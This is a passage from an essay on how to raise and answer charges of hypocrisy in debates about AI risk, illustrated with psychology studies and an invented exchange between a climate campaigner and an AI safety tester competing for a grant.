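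The neglect charge most resembles the unrelated misdeed in the experiment, since ignoring the climate doesn't contradict a warning about AI. It should therefore do less harm than the charge that an executive builds what he warns against. But the Americans in the experiment were judging whether their government should punish another country, and a government's own record is relevant to that. People deciding whether AI is dangerous have less reason to care about the speaker's record, so they may react less to either charge.

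### Raising a charge fairly

"AI doomers don't care about the climate" is an unfair charge because nobody in particular can answer it. An accuser who wants an answer should do four things:

1. Name a person, not a camp.
2. Cite both commitments, with the words or conduct and the dates, so that listeners can check them.
3. State the conclusion, such as "don't rely on her ranking of risks", so that listeners don't infer that her whole argument is false.
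4. Offer the ways out, by saying what would explain the inconsistency or which commitment the person could give up.

A critic who had searched Jacob Coxon's writing and found no comparison between AI and nuclear war could say to him: "You wrote that no other human activity is as dangerous as AI. I can't find where you compare it with nuclear war, so I don't think readers should rely on your ranking, although you may be right about AI companies. Have you made the comparison, or would you drop the ranking?" This charge is only slightly longer than an insult, and Coxon could answer it in a sentence.

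The accuser in an odds charge usually has no second commitment to cite, so she should ask the accused and wait for his answer, or look for a real risk he has turned down.

Checking a charge before making it matters because a bad impression is hard to undo. Scientific American's *The Truth about Hypocrisy* describes a 2007 experiment by psychologists David Rapp and Panayiota Kendeou, in which students read 24 stories about characters who first seemed sloppy or lazy and then did something that contradicted that impression. Fewer than half of the students changed their view of the character. Much of the damage from a false charge may therefore remain after the accuser withdraws it.

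### Answering a charge

Someone facing a charge can deny the alleged fact, show a relevant difference between the two cases, change either of the commitments said to conflict, or concede the fault and return to the argument. In a neglect charge, those commitments are what she says about AI and how she treats other risks. In an odds charge, they are accepting the risk from AI and refusing similar odds elsewhere.

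Denying a charge of neglect is enough when the record supports the denial, as it did for the signatories accused of forgetting nuclear war. A denial is an evasion when it addresses something other than the charge. If a critic calls a passage about global warming careless, replying "I care deeply about the climate" doesn't defend the passage.

The best answer to the charge is to point to a relevant difference between the two cases, if there is one. Aikin thinks even the child sent to bed at 7.30 has a legitimate complaint, since he doesn't know the reason and complaining gives his father a chance to explain it. Someone who relies on a difference should also accept it when it works against them. For example, an AI executive might say the benefits of AI justify a risk that no airline could take. If he then calls a rival reckless for taking the same risk for the same benefits, he needs a different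 defence.

Changing the first commitment often means making a smaller claim. Coxon could say that AI is one of the worst dangers, not the worst. This fully answers the charge if he sticks to it, but it is an evasion if he goes back to the larger claim in his next interview. *Which of the following two people is more of a hypocrite?*, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, advises people who change their minds to describe the arguments that persuaded them, because a less surprising reversal looks less hypocritical.

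A moderate stance can lose a speaker support, though. In six studies with 3,545 participants, *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) found that people who said lying was sometimes acceptable, and behaved accordingly, fared worse than hypocrites who condemned all lying. The studies covered only honesty, but if listeners treat other subjects the same way, a sceptic who admits he would accept some risk of catastrophe may lose more support than one who claims to accept none and acts otherwise.

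The second commitment can change too, and listeners seem to reward this. Attari and colleagues described a researcher to 1,772 people, some of whom were told that he used to waste energy but had reformed. They found him about as credible as one who had always used little energy. Fitting efficient light bulbs and adjusting his thermostat helped his credibility roughly as much as moving to a smaller house and installing solar panels. An AI researcher who adds a polite paragraph about climate change to her next report might satisfy an audience just as easily, but to answer a critic who said that her comparison of risks was careless, she would have to redo the comparison.

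Admitting the fault is an adequate answer when the argument doesn't depend on the speaker's good behaviour. Aikin suggests that his vegetarian who ate the plate of ribs could say that she was weak, and that delicious ribs made her principle hard to keep but not wrong. Her lapse doesn't weaken her case against eating meat. The same answer is an evasion if the speaker is asking people to trust her judgement, or if the fault is itself part of the danger. For example, an executive who admits he is a hypocrite for building a system he calls dangerous is still building it.

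Some people concede a charge but offer the excuse that nobody could do better. The writer Peter Schweizer accused Noam Chomsky of investing in the kinds of businesses he condemned, such as oil companies and military contractors. Chomsky asked whether he should live in a cabin in Montana instead, which Schweizer called a dodge. Chomsky had a point, because hardly anyone in a rich country can avoid such industries entirely. But an investor can avoid oil shares without moving to a cabin, so his reply didn't explain the investments he had chosen.

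### An exchange from start to finish

In this invented example, Helen runs a climate campaign and Martin tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Both have asked a foundation for the same $2 million. Martin tells the trustees that AI is the greatest danger of the next hundred years and that his project should get all the money. Helen says that AI people like him don't care about the climate, and Martin replies that she would never board a plane with those odds of crashing. The chair asks them both to start again and be specific.

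In the spring Martin published a report that ranked dangers by how many deaths he expected over the next century. It gave 90 million for AI, including 10 million from accidents short of extinction, such as failures of AI-run power grids. It gave 800,000 for climate change, because there it counted only deaths from the small chance of extinction. Helen, who speaks first, says that the trustees shouldn't rely on this ranking, and invites Martin to produce a fuller count or withdraw the ranking.

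The first test is what the charge is meant to prove. Helen wants to show only that Martin has compared the risks badly, which is relevant because he bases his request for money on that comparison.

Helen had planned to point to Martin's working hours, all spent on AI, as evidence that he neglects the climate. She drops this point because, like the donor who gave only to AI, he could be applying one rule to every risk. Crowding out does occur here, since any money Martin gets is money Helen doesn't. But that would be true even if he had spent ten years studying the climate, so it isn't evidence about his competence. His report is better evidence of neglect, because it leaves out every climate disaster that has survivors.

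The third test, about odds, doesn't apply to her charge, so she then asks whether a difference in probabilities could explain the gap in the report. It can't, because Martin included AI disasters with survivors but left out climate disasters with survivors without considering how likely they were. This double standard may affect the result. If heat and hunger caused by warming would kill 100 million people, climate change would rank above AI.

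Helen then suggests that Martin wanted AI to come first. He answers that he took the climate figure from a book about extinction and never looked further. One error is weak evidence for either explanation, so her charge does not get past the fifth test. She has discredited his ranking but not his tests of AI systems. Even a corrected ranking wouldn't settle how to spend the grant, because total deaths don't show how many $2 million would prevent. Martin concedes the omission, withdraws his claim to the whole sum and asks for half to continue his tests.

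Martin then accuses Helen of inconsistency. She wrote in a column that extinction from AI was science fiction and that nobody should spend a cent on it. The year before, she had campaigned against a nuclear plant near her town, although its operator put the chance of a large radioactive release at 1 in 100,000 per year. Martin puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 per cent over the next hundred years, or about 1 in 10,000 per year. He says she fought one risk and dismissed another that was ten times as likely and far deadlier, and asks her either to support some work on AI safety or to explain the difference.

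Martin's charge is better than his remark about the plane because it uses something Helen actually did. It also concludes only that she should revise or explain something, so it passes the first test. The second test doesn't apply because it is for neglect charges. On the third, the units now match but the sources differ, because the operator calculated its figure from the failure rates of parts and Martin is relying on his own judgement.

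Helen doesn't share that judgement. She puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million over the century. When Martin asks what she would do if it were 1 per cent, she says she would want the companies closed. They disagree about the probability, so his charge fails at the fourth test.

He tries once more, using her own figure. A one in a million chance of 8 billion deaths over a century comes to about 80 expected deaths a year. If a large release from the plant would kill 5,000 of the town's 50,000 residents, and the chance of one is 1 in 100,000 per year, that is one expected death every 20 years. He asks why she fought the plant and not AI.

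Helen answers that she was protecting her neighbours, each of whom would be 100 times as likely to die because of the plant as because of AI. That difference matters when she campaigns for her town. It doesn't help her much when she advises a foundation that wants to save lives anywhere in the world, so she still has to give the trustees a reason for spending nothing on AI. She could argue, for example, that no project would reduce such a small risk by enough to be worth the money.

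Helen and Martin both want the grant, so neither gains anything by accusing the other of wanting it. On the sixth test, the second version of each charge was worth raising. Helen's charge corrected a figure that the trustees might have used, and Martin's showed that their estimates of the chance of extinction differ by a factor of 10,000. The trustees should spend the rest of the meeting on that difference.

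### The cost of raising charges, and of never raising them

While Helen and Martin discuss his report and her campaign, they are not discussing whether AI systems are dangerous. When this becomes a habit, it creates what Aikin calls "a culture of deliberative hostility", in which some people withdraw or keep quiet. This could be particularly harmful in the debate about AI, because the people who know most about the newest systems often work for the companies that build them. If every warning from an employee leads to questions about his salary, some employees will say nothing.

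If nobody ever raised such charges, people could apply strict standards to others and lenient ones to themselves. A few days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Wright wrote in *In Defense of Whataboutism* (2022) that two invasions in the past two decades had outraged him, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and America's invasion of Iraq. He complained that most of America's foreign policy elite hated such comparisons. Since he condemned both invasions, he was asking for one standard, not excusing Russia.

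*Whataboutism in International Law* (2024) suggests that such an objection is relevant only when the accuser has a duty to treat the accused fairly, generally because the accuser is exercising public power. If a regulator blocked one company's AI system for failing a safety test but approved a rival's system that had failed the same test, the first company would have a real grievance, even though the rival's approval would not make its own system any safer. A private researcher has no similar duty to divide her time equally between AI and the climate.

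People can often challenge a double standard without accusing anyone. Martin could have asked the trustees what yearly chance of disaster they would accept from any new technology, and then applied their answer to both AI and the nuclear plant. Helen would not have had to defend her old campaign, and the meeting would have reached the disputed probability sooner. This doesn't work when a speaker asks people to take his word that a risk is worth taking, because they then need to ask him how he treats other risks.
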